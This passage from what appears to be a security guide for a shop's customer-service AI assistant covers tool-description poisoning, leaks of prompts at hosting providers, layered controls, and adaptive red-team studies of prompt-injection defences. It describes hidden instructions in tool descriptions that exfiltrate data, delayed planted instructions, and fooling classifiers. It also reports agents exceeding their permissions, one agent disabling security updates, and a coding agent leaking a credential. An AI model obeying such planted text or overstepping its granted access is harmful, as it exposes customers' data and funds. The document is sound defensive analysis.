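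The same digest lists a critical flaw in vLLM, software that runs models on servers. The flaw let an attacker take over the server through a malicious video link. A safe file format doesn't protect against flaws like this. It also doesn't protect against poisoning, because the weights of a poisoned model are just numbers.

### Tools connected through a common standard

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the agent's software requests a list of them with their descriptions. The shop could use MCP to connect a delivery company's tracking tool with little new code.

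*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study that monitored 177,436 tools on public servers. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tools that can make changes, rather than only read data, rose from 27 to 65 per cent. The paper also sorts 23 kinds of attack by the surface each uses. The examples in the table apply these categories to the shop.

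| Surface | What it includes | Kinds of attack | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Descriptions, inputs and results | 7 | A tracking tool's description contains an instruction to send it every customer's address |
| Transport | The connection between agent and server | 4 | An attacker captures a refund request and sends it again |
| Server | The program that offers the tools, and its components | 6 | A harmless tool changes after the shop approves it |
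| Composition | Combinations of tools, servers and agents | 6 | An order lookup and an email tool together leak an order |

A misleading tool description is dangerous partly because the person who approves the tool may never see the description. The security company Invariant Labs built a "Fact of the Day" tool with hidden instructions in its description that could get an agent to send out the user's entire WhatsApp history. The tool didn't need its own access to WhatsApp because the agent already had it.

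Acharya and Gupta also cite MCPTox, a benchmark built on 45 real servers, in which such attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini 72.8 per cent of the time. That model dates from 2024, and providers have since trained newer models to give text from tools less authority. But a model has to rely on a tool's description to use the tool correctly, so it can't ignore everything in it.

A tool can also change after approval, because the server may later send a different description. None of the three benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compare fully covers this. The shop's software could keep a copy of each approved description and disable the tool if the description changes. This wouldn't detect a change in the supplier's code, which runs on the supplier's computers and can change while the description stays the same.

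None of the 12 defences the two researchers examined covers more than 34 per cent of the 23 kinds of attack. They estimate that their own design, which combines several defences, would in theory cover 91 per cent. These percentages give every kind of attack the same weight, so a defence that completely stopped only the attack the shop most feared would score about 4 per cent. The percentages also don't measure how often a defence succeeds.

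### Old permission errors with more to reach

Some flaws in AI products have little to do with AI. In July 2026, researchers were able to forge clicks in Claude for Chrome because, as Constantin reports, the extension never checked whether a click was real. The same error would hardly matter in an extension that changes the colours of web pages, but Claude for Chrome could read the user's email.

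Platforms for building agents can make such errors worse, because they often store the keys to every service their agents use. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in Langflow, one such platform, to its list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Part of Langflow didn't check that visitors had logged in before running code they submitted. Web developers have known about this type of flaw for decades. It could have given attackers control of a company's email and customer database if the company had connected Langflow to them.

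Prompt injection tests would not have found either of these flaws. A team reviewing an AI product should therefore look for ordinary software errors first, and judge their severity by everything the agent can access.

### What a deployer trusts a provider with

When the shop uses a hosted model, it sends each prompt to another company's computers. Rescorla writes that this requires trusting the provider not to misuse the data and to return appropriate answers. The data includes the results of tool calls, so when the assistant looks up an order, the provider receives it too. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the provider's server normally has to decrypt it to run the model.

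The shop also depends on the provider to keep the model available and not to replace it with a worse one. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a product that could use only that model would have stopped working.

A request to a model sometimes passes through several companies. An aggregator such as OpenRouter accepts requests and forwards them to many inference providers, the companies that run the models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that a privacy setting binds only the company that receives the request, while every company along the route can see the whole prompt and answer. One common setting is "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them.

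### Two million planted secrets

A customer normally has no way to check such a promise. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the security company Dragos tested providers with canaries, which are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains the method:

1. From July to November 2026, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained its own secrets, such as a web link or a working key to an empty account at Amazon's cloud service.
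2. They recorded the model, route and privacy setting for each prompt.
3. They watched for anyone opening a link or trying a key. Because each secret was in only one prompt, its use identified the prompt that somebody had read.

The researchers also traced about 2,000 of the routes that prompts took. Several hundred included a system they couldn't identify.

Attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. The attackers tested some keys within hours, and Dragos thinks they almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

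In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting. That setting is a promise not to store prompts, so it doesn't protect them from an attacker who copies them as they arrive. Moore thinks this happened in the largest breach, where some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. This is good evidence of where the attackers were, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

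Other leaks didn't require a break-in. On a marketplace that sends requests to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and kept the prompts. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into a test server by hand. Dragos also found that a router (a service that forwards requests) was sending some traffic to the marketplace without disclosing it.

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened links from more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. One link turned up in a workplace chat 24 days later, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Someone must have stored that link, whether or not they kept the rest of the prompt.

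Some opened links may have an innocent explanation. The Chinese model maker MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including zero-retention ones, and opened some automatically. It has turned this off on the routes where it confirmed the problem, and it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Dragos also recorded large US providers opening links. A used key is much stronger evidence of theft than an opened link, because security scanning doesn't require logging in to somebody's account.

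OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. Some of the withdrawals were precautions, so 125 isn't a count of leaks. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and the three providers it removed may not be the three that Dragos found.

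The inference provider Together AI disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that a subset of prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that collection in a public code repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoy credentials. The agent's mistake seems accidental, but it exposed material that the company could have deleted after testing.

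The study proves that prompts leaked but can't measure how many, because a thief who wanted customers' addresses could read a prompt, ignore the keys and leave no trace.

### Hosted or local

The shop could buy access from the company that runs the model, go through an aggregator or run a model on its own computers.

| | Direct access | Through an aggregator | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read prompts | The provider | The aggregator, the provider and any reseller between them | The shop |
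| Who controls the model version | The provider | The provider, and whoever chooses the route | The shop |
| Who must fix the server software | The provider | Each company on the route | The shop |

Dragos considers direct access to the provider the least exposed way to use a hosted service, though the provider can still suffer a breach. Customers who use an aggregator should choose the providers behind it and read the settings closely. On OpenRouter, turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on customers' data, but not those that only store it. A separate setting, off by default, excludes providers that may store data.

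Some software for running models on one's own computer can also send prompts to remote servers, as Ollama does in its cloud mode. Rescorla considers local models somewhat safer, but warns that they may still behave maliciously if someone untrustworthy trained them.

The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for running models costs $6,950, less than the shop's monthly bill of $10,000 for a hosted model. However, the shop's 500,000 replies a month average one every five seconds, and many more come at busy times. One small machine might not keep up, and the shop would need staff to maintain it. Dragos thinks that for most teams, running their own models makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

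The shop can also send the provider less data. To confirm a delivery address, the model could write a placeholder, which the order software would replace with the real address before showing the reply. The provider would receive the address only if the customer typed it.

### A checklist for suppliers

Each of these checks covers a gap that others leave.

| Check | Reason | What it can't detect |
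|---|---|---|
| Known origin | Avoids copies from impostors | An attacker who has taken over the real developer's account |
| Signatures | Show that a file hasn't changed since the developer signed it | Poisoning or bad code that was there before signing |
| Fixed versions | Keep an update out until somebody chooses it | Flaws in the chosen version, or changes on a supplier's server |
| Review of tool changes | Catches new descriptions and wider permissions | New code behind an unchanged description |
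| Separate credentials | Limit what one stolen key opens and show which tool it came from | Misuse within that key's permitted access |
| Contract terms on data | Set rules for storage, training, resellers and notice of a breach | A breach or broken promise that the supplier hides or hasn't noticed |
| Planted test secrets | Reveal that somebody read a prompt and used what was in it | A thief who only reads |

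Checking where software comes from and pinning it to a fixed version work best together. On 31 March 2026, attackers took over the account of the lead maintainer of Axios, a code library that programs use to make web requests, and published two malicious versions. Darktrace's *When Trust Becomes the Attack Surface* puts the library's downloads at 100 million a week. An origin check would have passed the malicious versions because they came from the maintainer's real account, but a team that had pinned an earlier version would not have installed them automatically.

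But a team that never updates keeps old flaws, such as the one in PyTorch's loading setting. A team can wait a week or so before accepting routine updates, which gives others time to notice a hijacked release. It can install security fixes as soon as it has checked them.

Giving each tool its own key applies least privilege to credentials. If the tracking tool's key can only read delivery status, leaking it doesn't expose refunds. Together AI's leak is also a reason to keep keys for customers' data away from coding agents that can publish code.

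Contracts offer less protection than they appear to. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, customers may lack the bargaining power to impose terms and the technical means to see what happens further up the supply chain. The shop probably can't rewrite a large provider's contract, but it can compare standard terms and refuse a supplier that won't name its subcontractors. A promise to report breaches promptly would not have helped with the three providers Dragos found, because none of them knew about the breach.

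Planted secrets are the only check on the list that could have alerted the shop in those cases. Suppose an attacker copies 1 per cent of the shop's requests at random and tries every key in them. If the shop plants a different fake key in each of 300 test conversations, the chance that the attacker uses at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In the largest breach Dragos found, the known thefts came in short bursts. The shop should therefore send about ten test conversations a day for a month rather than 300 in one afternoon. The tests should use the same route and privacy settings as real conversations. The shop should keep the fake keys out of customers' conversations, because the model might repeat one to somebody who innocently tries it.

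## Choosing controls that fit together

A planted secret can reveal that a supplier leaked the shop's prompts, but it won't stop a customer from talking the assistant into a false refund. Most controls have gaps like this. The table gives the main effect of each control on four threats. "Prevents" means the control stops some cases before they start, "limits" means it reduces the damage, and "detects" means it raises an alarm that a person or program must still act on. A compromised component is a model, tool or supplier that an attacker has tampered with.

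| Control | Accidental harm | Hostile user | Hostile content | Compromised component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | No help |
| Training the model's behaviour | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | No help |
| Answers based on trusted documents | Prevents | No help | Prevents | No help |
| Account checks and bans | No help | Prevents | No help | No help |
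| Origin checks and signatures | No help | No help | No help | Prevents |
| Fixed versions of models and tools | Prevents | No help | No help | Prevents |
| Separate jobs for strangers' text and private data | No help | No help | Limits | Limits |
| Least privilege | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Fixed limits on amounts, recipients and spending | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Sandbox | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
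| Human approval of actions | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Classifiers | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Logs that somebody reviews | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Planted test secrets | No help | No help | No help | Detects |

Six controls help against all four threats, and all six either limit damage or detect it. A control that prevents harm has to address the cause, and the four threats have different causes. A $50 refund limit, by contrast, works the same way whether the refund came from a misunderstanding, a dishonest customer, a planted review or a poisoned model.

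The limit fails if an attacker compromises the refund software that enforces it. The shop could therefore ask its payment company to enforce a second limit on the day's total.

The marks show what kind of help a control gives, but not how much. Rules in the system prompt have the same marks as training, yet four of six agents in Nandy's experiment exceeded their permissions despite such rules. In the last column, a classifier might catch a dangerous answer from a poisoned model, but it can't detect a provider copying prompts.

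Some controls also protect less than people assume. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes how human approval can fail when an agent gives a misleading reason for an action or spreads a dangerous action over several harmless-looking steps. A signed tool can still have a malicious description. Programs that scan add-ons for malicious code can miss harmful instructions in plain English. A sandbox doesn't keep hostile text out of the prompt, so an agent inside one can still give a customer a false answer.

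Controls work best together when they fail for different reasons. Suppose attackers plant 100 hostile reviews, the model resists 98 per cent of them and a filter catches 80 per cent. If the two fail independently, the expected number that succeed is

100 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4

But if the two reviews that fool the model also fool the filter, both attacks succeed. This could well happen when the filter is also a language model trained on similar examples. A refund limit doesn't depend on the text of the reviews, so no wording can get around it.

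### The evidence for 452 safeguards

Truong-Le and colleagues published their review in November 2026 and included sources up to July. They screened 186 sources and kept 98, in which they found 284 attacks and 452 safeguards. They counted two attacks separately if they worked differently or entered at different points, but not if only the wording or the target model differed. The largest groups were attacks on tools (70), prompt injection (57), and malicious add-ons and other supply chain attacks (51).

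The researchers linked a safeguard to an attack when a source explicitly connected the two or tested one against the other. They found 660 links but rated the protection only where someone had tested the safeguard against the attack.

| Rating | Meaning | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Deals with the way the attack works and leaves it little success | 32 |
| Partial | Makes a real difference but leaves important gaps | 107 |
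| Limited | Weak, indirect or easy to break | 139 |
| Not evaluated | Nobody tested this pair | 382 |

Direct tests exist for 278 links (42 per cent), and 32 of those links (11.5 per cent) showed strong protection. One link was rated limited because AgentPoison, an attack that plants text in the documents an agent searches, still worked when its developers tested it against a filter for improbable-looking text.

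Researchers who present a new attack often test existing defences to show that the attack gets past them, which adds "limited" ratings to these figures. Some safeguards in the 382 untested links may be excellent, so the figures don't mean that only one safeguard in nine works. Each link pairs a single safeguard with a single attack, so the ratings can't show how well several controls work together. The number of attacks in each group reflects what researchers have published, not what attackers do most.

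The counts also depend on judgement. Two coders working separately produced 367 distinct attack records between them, but both coders found only 164 of these. Where their records matched, they agreed on the class of attack 79 per cent of the time, but on what a safeguard protects only 41 per cent. The team resolved disagreements by rechecking the sources. It doesn't report how often the coders agreed on the strong, partial and limited ratings.

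The review leaves out ordinary model errors, so it provides no evidence for the accidental harm column of the first table. A safeguard with a strong rating might not protect a customer from bad advice about bleach.

The breakdown by type of safeguard is more useful to the shop. The researchers classed 247 safeguards as preventing attacks, 141 as detecting them and 48 as containing the damage. Only 14 repair what an attack changed, and 2 support wider recovery. Least privilege, sandboxes and human approval belong to the group of 48, although they help against every threat in the first table. That group may be small partly because limits are ordinary software engineering, which gives researchers less to publish. If a shop chose its controls by how often papers propose them, it would have too few limits, even with plenty of filters.

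### Where the two duties conflict

Logs help against all four threats, but they also hold data that attackers want. Together AI's leak came from prompts that the company had saved for testing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, advises operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory and the model's internal reasoning, but also warns that the sensitive information in these systems attracts attackers. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires operators to log users' actions and to tell users how the operator will use and store their data. This disclosure is fair to users but doesn't make the logs safer.

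The usual compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The shop could keep the order number and amount from each tool call for a year, but delete the text of conversations after 30 days unless somebody flagged them. A thief who copied the text would get about 100,000 conversations instead of 1.2 million. But deleting text early can destroy evidence. The poisoned memory in Chu's example took effect after six weeks, and by then a 30-day limit would have removed the text that planted it. If the shop ever gives its assistant a memory, it should keep the source of each entry for as long as the entry exists.

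Explaining a refusal can also cause a conflict, because a customer needs to know what to do next, but an attacker can use the explanation to improve the next attempt. ETSI wants users to know about prohibited uses and likely failures, and wants developers to check that a model's outputs don't let users work out its non-public details. An operator can do both by explaining the rule without revealing how the detector works. For example, the assistant can tell a customer that a member of staff must handle refunds above $50. It shouldn't show the customer a classifier's score, because an attacker could use the score to see whether each rewording was closer to getting past the classifier.

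There is little evidence on how much explanations help attackers, but the backlash over Claude Fable 5's hidden limits shows that secrecy has drawbacks. Attackers can learn from even a bare refusal that an attempt failed, so withholding the reason from everyone gains little. Slowing down an account after repeated refusals harms honest customers less than withholding reasons does.

Stricter filters stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did after the Amazon bypass. Refusing can be dangerous, because a customer who has mixed two cleaning products and feels dizzy may use the same words as someone who wants to make toxic gas. Suppose 200 customers a month mention mixing products, and two of them mean harm. Blocking all 200 would withhold safety advice from 198 people, and the other two could still find the same warning on the bottle.

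The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. That works for a refund, which can wait until morning, but a customer who is breathing fumes needs help immediately. The shop should be strict about actions it can't undo and more generous with information that protects people. It can show all 200 customers the manufacturer's warning and an emergency number, while refusing to explain how to produce the gas.

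Attackers can target the classifiers that protect a model. Qi and colleagues note that filters on a model's inputs and outputs reduce accidental harm but remain vulnerable to text written to fool them. The national agencies recommend a second agent that checks each new task against policy, but hostile text may fool that agent too if the agent reads it. In one test in the November review, a filter based on LlamaGuard, a model made to classify unsafe text, gave only limited protection against malicious tool descriptions. An attacker can also trigger false alarms to keep the staff busy. If another company runs the classifier, that company can read the shop's prompts.

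A classifier does less harm when fooled if it has no tools and can return only a label from a fixed list. If it uses a different kind of model from the assistant's, the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. The shop must also decide what happens if the classifier stops working. While it is down, refunds should wait, and questions about dangerous products should get the manufacturer's warning.

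### What official documents ask for

An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned overlays, including one for assistants built on language models and two for agents. The project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

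NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but by early December 2026 its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) listed only a concept paper and an outline. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts sales, so it offers little for the shop's assistant.

Guidance on agents is more developed. In joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on May 1, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to increase the agents' independence in stages. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The guidance also covers agents that cause harm without an attacker, such as one that turns off security updates to avoid restarting a server.

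One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the shop. A customer support agent uses a scheduling tool from another company, and the software checks the agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over the tool, misuses those permissions and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions again for each request would have made the stolen access much less useful.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, issued its own guidance in August. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that it called for sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls. Formal guidance will replace this interim version, according to Heaton (2026) in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. The centre wants organisations to decide how much independence an agent needs before they choose technical controls,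 and not to rely on the safety features built into the model.

The UK also has a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI. DSIT (2025), the government's science and technology department, published it in January 2025 and planned to submit it to ETSI as the basis for a standard. ETSI adopted the European version on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the government would soon update the UK code to match, but by May it had listed no update.

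The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The shop would count as a "system operator" and would have to test the assistant before launch, give it only the permissions it needs, and tell customers before switching to a new version of the model.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its cybersecurity article applies only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires these systems to be accurate, as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and able to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to change how they behave. That phrase clearly covers a stranger who plants a review, but it less clearly covers a customer who uses an ordinary account to attack the system. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity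 provisions.

Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, give companies more time to meet key obligations under the EU AI Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the deadlines as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, but the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026, so customers in the EU should be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system.

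| Document | Duty it covers | Must the shop follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's overlays | Security | No, they are optional and unfinished |
| Joint guidance on agents | Security, and harm that agents cause by accident | No, it is advice |
| NCSC's interim guidance | Security, and unintended actions by agents | No, it is advice |
| UK code of practice | Mainly security | No, it is voluntary |
| ETSI's standard | Mainly security | Only if a law or contract requires it |
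| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Both | Probably not, and the article doesn't apply to anyone until December 2027 |

A shop could follow all the security advice and still have an assistant that gives dangerous answers about cleaning products. Article 15's accuracy requirement probably doesn't apply to this assistant, so the shop has to set its own rules for what the assistant tells customers. The shop may still be responsible for bad advice under ordinary consumer law.

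### What the shop should do first

At the third stage, the shop's map has nine paths from an untrusted entry to an exit. Taken literally, the agencies' advice to avoid sensitive tasks would rule out many of them, because refunds move money and order records contain addresses. The shop can keep most of the benefit by closing some paths and restricting the others.

| Entry | Reply in the chat | Refund | Outgoing email |
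|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Allowed, with only the customer's own orders | Staff approve each one at first | Allowed, but only to the address on the order |
| Incoming email | Closed | Closed | Staff approve each draft |
| Reviews | Allowed, with no private data in the prompt | Closed | Closed |

This closes four paths and assigns a staff member to two others. A person must now approve every use of the path from incoming to outgoing email, which had the highest damage score on the shop's map.

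The shop should put these controls in place before launch, starting with the ones that protect against the most serious losses:

1. The order software checks the customer's login on every request, and each tool has its own key with only the access it needs.
2. The refund software pays only the card that bought the goods and never more than their price. The mail software allows no recipient except the address on the order.
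3. Product questions, order questions and incoming email run as separate jobs, so that a stranger's text never shares a prompt with another customer's data.
4. Fixed text handles questions about dangerous products and signs of a crisis.
5. The software records every tool call, and staff can switch off refunds and email from wherever they are.

The third control closes the four paths. The fourth control does little against attackers, but it is worth including because a customer could be injured on the first day.

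The first version should leave out several features. The assistant doesn't need memory between conversations, because the order database already holds the facts that matter. The chat window shouldn't load images or links automatically. The shop shouldn't include add-on tools from other companies until it has time to check them. Customers lose some convenience, but the assistant can answer questions and handle returns without these features.

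The shop should also wait to automate refunds, even though approving all 3,000 a month takes staff 50 hours. After a few months, if staff rarely reject refunds of $50 or less, the shop can automate those. If these smaller refunds make up 80 per cent of the total, staff will have 600 a month left to review, which takes 10 hours.

The shop will then need a daily limit as well. If the 2,400 monthly automatic refunds average $20, they come to about $1,600 a day, so a limit of $2,500 leaves room for busy days. An attacker who keeps getting $50 refunds can take no more than $2,500 a day, and any further requests go to staff. Honest customers may wait longer during an attack, but they will still get their money.

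Once the software removes links from answers about products, a hostile review can usually do no worse than mislead a customer about a product, so a classifier for planted reviews can come later.

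## Testing the protections and responding to failures

Before launch, the shop should test its assistant on conversations like those its customers will have, to estimate how often it gives dangerous advice by accident. The shop should also have testers try to steal refunds through the assistant, changing their approach after each failure.

### Estimating how often accidents happen

For accidents, staff can take a random sample of realistic conversations, judge every answer and count the failures. Suppose they test 300 conversations and find no dangerous answers. If 1 per cent of all conversations went wrong, the chance of 300 independent conversations without a failure would be

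0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If about 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, the shop would need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take 1,000 hours to judge at two minutes each.

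Testing the dangerous topics separately takes fewer tests. If 200 customers a month mention mixing cleaning products, a random sample of 300 conversations has a 55 per cent chance of including none of them. The shop could test 300 realistic questions about mixing products instead. If every answer is safe, the failure rate for these questions is probably below 1 per cent, or at most about two conversations a month.

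Even when a test finds failures, the estimated failure rate is rough. Three failures in 300 trials give an estimated rate of 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. A version of the assistant that fails three times in 300 trials therefore isn't clearly better than one that fails six times.

These calculations assume independent trials. If staff write 30 questions and reword each one ten times, the assistant may answer all ten versions correctly for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the true failure rate could still be about 10 per cent even if the assistant passes them all. The sample also has to match real use in length and messiness, which Summer Yue's small test inbox did not.

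### Letting testers adapt

An attacker can keep trying, so a 1 per cent chance of getting a false refund on each attempt becomes a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of getting at least one over 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true chance can be higher or lower. If an attacker learns from failures and their chance rises steadily from 1 to 3 per cent over the 100 attempts, they have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if one trick in a hundred always works and the others never do, an attacker who picks a trick at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance.

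Many published tests run a fixed list of known attacks, often the same list that developers used while building the defence, so they don't include attackers who learn from earlier attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods that adapted to each defence. In the automated versions, a program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attack. More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences.

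The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. One defence marks which text the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for agents, succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these two, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Adaptive attacks also got past three of the four filters in the study more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

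The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much work it would take. The rates therefore don't predict what a casual thief would achieve, and Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. All 12 defences depend on how a model or classifier responds to text, so the study didn't test fixed limits in ordinary software, such as the shop's rule that refunds go only to the card that bought the goods.

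People remain valuable as testers. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. After its first experiments on agents, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also concluded that tests need to adapt, even when a system already resists known attacks.

The shop can't afford 500 testers, but it could pay two people for a week. They should work on a copy of the assistant with invented orders, and be able to use ordinary customer accounts, post reviews and send emails. The shop should also explain its defences to them, since a real attacker may have months to work those out. If they make 2,000 attempts without getting a false refund, the defences have withstood that much effort from those two people, but someone else might still break them.

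### What the public competitions found

Public competitions bring in far more testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The organisers give an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent, which they calculate from user sessions instead of attempts. Indirect attacks, through content the agent read, succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks.

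*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant from 839 participants. To succeed, a planted email had to turn up in the assistant's search, get past the defences and trigger the right tool with the right details. Attacks from the collection defeated Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, 32 per cent of the time. In earlier tests, the success rate against the same defence was 2 per cent for AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96 per cent for the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues. The tasks differed, which may explain part of the gap, but a buyer who saw only the 2 per cent figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

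A later competition tested 13 models from 2025. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 8,648 successful attacks in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

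Participants could see the whole conversation before they attacked, which real attackers usually can't, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Attacks that build up over several turns might succeed more often. Several of the researchers worked for companies whose models they were ranking.

The results show how the assumption that attempts are independent fails in practice. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, as they would at a constant rate, but for several models they jumped, probably when someone found a method that worked and participants reused it. Failures also varied by scenario, with Opus 4.5 failing in only 13 of 37. At 0.5 per cent per attempt, the simple formula gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If participants had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios, the chance would be about 76 per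 cent in each of those 13 and unknown, but probably low, in the other 24. An average rate can therefore misstate the danger to a particular asset in either direction.

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. But none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with limited time should start with attacks that have worked on strong models.

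Newer models resist the old lists better, but a different test can still produce very different results. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Nassi (2026) tested nine commercial agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, 30 times each. Plainly worded planted instructions succeeded at most once in 30 trials (3 per cent). When the instructions were set to take effect later, they succeeded 43 to 83 per cent of the time.

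Cost limits how much adaptive testing researchers do. In *AutoPI* (2026), AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 4.1 per cent of scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10.4 per cent on the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B. The study then used four adaptive attackers, each making hundreds of attempts per scenario. It left out stronger models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 because testing them would have exceeded its budget.

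### What a trustworthy result states

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of attacks on agents, including only studies that had released code, data or other material for inspection. Only seven tested a defence, and 16 covered single agents rather than groups. Because of how the studies were selected, these counts don't describe the whole field. Released code also doesn't guarantee that anyone else can reproduce a result.

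The researchers found that "attack success" meant different things in different studies. They distinguish three levels of success, in which an attack may change what the model writes, change what the agent decides to do, or cause real damage outside the agent. Suppose testers plant 100 hostile reviews in the shop. Twenty change the assistant's answer, five make it request a refund, and the refund software rejects all five requests. The attack success rate is 20, 5 or 0 per cent, depending on the level measured.

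A test report is much more useful if it states six things:

- What the attacker knew and could reach. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who didn't know its design and 95 per cent of the time against one who did.
- How many attempts the attacker made. The organisers of the 2025 competition reused 4,700 of its best attacks on 19 models. One attempt per scenario broke the models in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and ten attempts broke most models in nearly all of them.
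- Whether the testers adapted, and to what. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually open about this. It explains that Gray Swan tested the model on 85 recorded agent sessions with an automated attacker trained against Claude models, and warns readers to be cautious when comparing models.
- What harm counted as a success.
- How much useful function the defence cost. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a new evaluation of prompt injection detectors, left out two that flagged every harmless passage from software documentation. A detector that flags everything catches every attack, but nobody can use it.
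- The exact version and settings. Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks on the model Kimi K2. They worked 30 per cent of the time with its reasoning mode on and 35 per cent with it off.

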